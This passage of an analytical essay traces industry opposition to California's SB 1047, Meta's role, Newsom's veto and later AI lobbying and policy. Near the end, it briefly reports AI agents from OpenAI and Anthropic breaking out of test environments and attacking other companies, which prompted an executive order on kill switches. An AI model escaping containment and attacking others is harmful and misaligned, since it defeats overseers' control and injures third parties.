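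Wiener also said that companies had made similar threats over the state's 2018 data privacy law and had not carried them out. This is a fair reason to doubt the threats, but the privacy law regulated how companies handled personal data, while SB 1047 could have made a developer pay for a catastrophe that somebody else caused with its model. Their staying also doesn't show that the privacy law cost them nothing. SB 53 hasn't settled whether companies would have left over SB 1047, because its duties and penalties are much lighter.

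Lofgren raised the more credible possibility that companies would stay but "simply not release models in California". She cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. Wiener's reply addressed only the claim that companies would leave. A company can fairly easily keep a chatbot out of one state, but it can't do that with published weights, so in practice Meta would have had to release its largest open models everywhere or not at all.

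## Industry coordination and the governor's veto

Business groups had already been campaigning against SB 1047 for three months when Sherman wrote to Wiener in late June 2024. Some of the bill's supporters saw the opposition as coordinated. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the industry had activated a network of AI companies, producing a campaign out of proportion to public opinion.

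Whether Meta took part in such an operation depends on what counts as coordination. Companies can coordinate by signing a joint letter, belonging to or funding the same organisation, or drafting their texts together. They can also reach the same position independently because they have the same interests, which isn't coordination.

### Joint letters and shared organisations

The California Chamber of Commerce led the early opposition. On 26 March it wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee with seven other associations, in a letter published by CCIA (2024). On 8 May it wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee with nine others, in a letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024). In both letters, the groups complained that the bill "almost exclusively focuses on developer liability" and would impede open-source releases, and they argued that liability should rest with the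 user who intended the harm. Sherman made similar complaints in June, but Meta had signed neither letter.

Meta also did not sign the August 2024 joint letter, published by NetChoice (2024), that asked Newsom for a veto. Its eight signatories included NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom. They called the bill's catastrophic harms "entirely theoretical" and wanted the state to target people who misused AI instead of the companies that developed it.

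Meta belonged to some of the organisations behind these letters. It was a member of the Chamber of Progress, along with Google, Amazon and Apple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). It also belonged to CCIA, TechNet and NetChoice. But membership doesn't show that Meta directed what they wrote. The August letter did not discuss open-source models, which were Meta's main concern. On its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the Chamber of Progress objected that the bill would give the largest technology companies an unfair advantage, even though its own members included several of those companies.

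Meta's closest tie was to the AI Alliance, which it launched with IBM and more than 50 other founding members and collaborators. The Alliance publicly criticised SB 1047 in May 2024, a month before Sherman's letter. It later backed a veto, the outcome Meta wanted, arguing that the bill would burden open-source development, limit startups' access to advanced models and make people more reliant on proprietary systems. Meta's own argument was very similar. However, the Alliance also included universities, NASA and the physics laboratory CERN, and it did not name the people who drafted its statement.

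### Shared wording

The wording of Sherman's published letter resembles that of the Chamber of Commerce coalition's earlier letters. Both endorsed Wiener's goal, which Sherman described as "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models" and the coalition as "ensuring the safe and responsible development of AI". Sherman warned of "regulatory fragmentation" and objected to "unrealistic obligations", while the coalition had cited an "already-fragmenting AI regulatory landscape" and "unrealistic expectations".

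These are stock phrases. Lobbyists routinely praise a bill's aims before opposing it, and "fragmentation" is the usual complaint about state technology laws. The coalition's own two letters are an example of shared drafting. Ronak Daylami, a policy advocate at the Chamber of Commerce, signed both, and the May letter repeats whole paragraphs of the March letter word for word. None of Sherman's quoted sentences matches the coalition's letters that closely, but reporters published so little of his five pages that the rest could contain a longer match.

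The coalition's arguments also differed from Sherman's. Neither of its letters included Sherman's complaint about startups. Sherman wrote that the bill's standards did not exist, while the coalition mostly called them vague or infeasible. Both wanted California to wait for federal agencies to finish their work on testing.

Proof of joint drafting would have to come from drafts or private messages, which are hard to obtain. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for legislative records on SB 53, the Senate Rules Committee supplied letters from companies and organisations to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The committee cited an exemption that allows the legislature to withhold them. Messages between companies would be even harder to get.

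There is better evidence of borrowing among other opponents. For *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* (2025), the documentary maker Michaël Trazzi compared letters against the bill and concluded that several talking points began with Andreessen Horowitz, then appeared in the arguments of the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and members of Congress, and finally in a statement by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Much of the borrowing was public, and opponents could repeat one another's arguments simply by reading them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter when it wrote to Newsom, and the August coalition quoted a letter from eight members of California's congressional delegation.

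### Opponents with their own reasons

The opposition was too varied to have been a single campaign. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) described "unlikely divisions and alliances" within academia, industry and government. Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI argued that regulation was best left to the federal government. It had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, and CalMatters' *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* listed it with Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies lobbying against the bill.

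The largest AI companies were divided over the bill. Anthropic made its support conditional on amendments, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division, and cautiously backed the bill after Wiener changed it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported it.

Opponents outside the large companies had other motives. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) shared Meta's concern for open-source developers, but they supported the bill's goals and asked Wiener to improve it. Hugging Face had ties to Meta's network as a founding member of the AI Alliance, but it was more conciliatory than the Alliance. Lofgren objected that AI was a matter for federal law and that the science was not ready. Some Meta employees joined staff from other AI companies in signing a letter that urged Newsom to approve the bill.

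Most likely, Meta took part in the organised opposition through its trade associations and the AI Alliance, but wrote its own letter for its own reasons. Llama gave it a sufficient motive, which Google and OpenAI lacked for their leading models.

### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom made two main objections. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". It also didn't take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

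The associations had raised both objections in their coalition letter of 26 March, complaining that the bill equated size with risk and regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". They had also sent a copy to the governor's legislative office. Neither objection appears in the published parts of Sherman's letter.

| Point | Sherman's published objections | Coalition letter, March 2024 | Newsom's veto message |
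|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on open-source developers | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| Liability for other people's uses | Yes, in a reporter's paraphrase | Yes | Absent |
| Loss to startups | Yes | Absent | Absent |
| Testing standards not ready | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fragmented regulation | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Harm to innovation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size a poor measure of risk | Absent | Yes | Yes, a main objection |
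| Rules should depend on use | Absent | Yes | Yes, a main objection |

The table shows only that Newsom's reasons were closer to the coalition's than to Meta's. He could have reached them himself or heard them from somebody else. Still, the table is evidence against one common criticism of the veto. Scott Alexander, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill for his blog post *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, doubted that anyone opposed the bill because it left out small models. Eight trade associations had made that complaint six months earlier. But they used it to attack the threshold and did not propose stricter rules for small models, so Alexander was right that nobody was lobbying for the broader bill Newsom seemed to want.

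Newsom disagreed outright with Meta about fragmentation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He agreed in general terms about innovation, noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not predict that any of them would leave. CalMatters reported that at a symposium in May, before Sherman's letter, he had warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it overregulated or chased "a shiny object".

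The closest overlap with Sherman was on standards, although Newsom did not write that they were missing. He wrote that California's rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was still developing guidance on national security risks. Sherman had made a similar point about unfinished work, but the wording suggests that Newsom drew on Lofgren. In her August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words. Lofgren also described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy", and Newsom described AI itself the same way.

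An eight-word match is stronger evidence of borrowing than anything linking Sherman to the Chamber of Commerce, although Newsom's staff could have found the phrase in another letter. Meta's views may still have reached Newsom indirectly. The House Science Committee Democrats wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that their staff constantly discussed AI risks with industry, open-source developers, venture capital firms and others. Meta could have made its arguments in those discussions, but the letter doesn't show that it did.

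### Who received credit for the veto

News reports usually named Meta as an opponent without claiming that it had changed Newsom's mind. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed it with Google and OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times went a little further, reporting that the veto added to criticism that Newsom sided too often with Meta, Google and other powerful companies. It also reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024. That sum covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047, so it is weak evidence of how hard Meta fought the bill.

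Days before the veto, Newsom suggested that private conversations mattered, describing SB 1047 as the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He did not name the callers. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog asserted that Meta was among the companies that lobbied his office to kill the bill. But it also listed Anthropic, which had moved to cautious support by then, so the list is unreliable evidence of what each company did at the end.

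The most detailed accounts attributed the veto to investors. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said that Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against the bill and had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. It also said that the investor Ron Conway had lobbied hard against the bill. It mentioned Meta only as one of the companies that had already promised to test their models. Alexander counted Meta among the opponents but thought that Conway had probably influenced Newsom most, because he was one of the governor's largest donors and had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. Both accounts are openly hostile to the veto, and both infer influence from money and friendship without citing a witness to the decision.

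Other accounts referred to the industry without naming Meta. Friedland (2024), in *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*, wrote that observers credited lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and opposition from prominent members of Congress. In a press release from his office, Wiener criticised the lack of oversight of "massive corporations", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". A CalMatters report carried by Lost Coast Outpost (2026), *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, described fierce opposition from "several, but not all" of the largest developers.

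None of these accounts credits Sherman's letter with the veto. Opposition from Meta's trade associations also did not always sway Newsom. In the same month, he signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors, which the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had both opposed. The law directly affected Facebook and Instagram.

### Meta and California since the veto

Meta was more accommodating towards SB 53. A company spokesman called it a step towards balanced regulation but said it could be improved. Tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill before Newsom signed it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

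At the same time, Meta began spending heavily on state elections. In 2025 it launched two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. One aimed to elect AI-friendly lawmakers in California, and the other to oppose what Meta considered excessive state regulation of AI, as Wolffe reported in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*. By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into the two, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Meta and Google also each gave $5 million to another committee, California Leads, as Greene (2026) reported in *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races*.

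The evidence of shared funding is much clearer for the 2026 legislative races than for SB 1047, because Meta and Google paid into the same committee. Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in those races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). Wolffe (2026) found in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million in all and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats.

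San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, raised more from the industry than any other candidate for governor, but he had about 4 percent of the primary vote when Greene reported. Garry Tan, whose company Y Combinator had fought SB 1047, still helped fund a super PAC that supported Wiener's campaign for Congress.

Newsom, meanwhile, moved towards parts of the bill he had vetoed. On 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies, he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He told state agencies to recommend possible changes to the law by 16 November. They had to consider independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, outside verification of the companies' safety documents, incident reports extended to cover loss of control, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Newsom again noted that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in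 California, but this time he argued that the state's record showed that innovation and growth were "fully compatible" with regulation.

The order did not itself impose any of these requirements on AI companies. Developer liability for modified copies, the provision that had mattered most to Meta, was not among the changes Newsom told the agencies to study. However, the kill switch could revive the dispute over open models, because the order did not repeat SB 1047's limit on the shutdown duty. Without that limit, a law requiring a working kill switch could stop Meta from publishing the weights of a frontier model.
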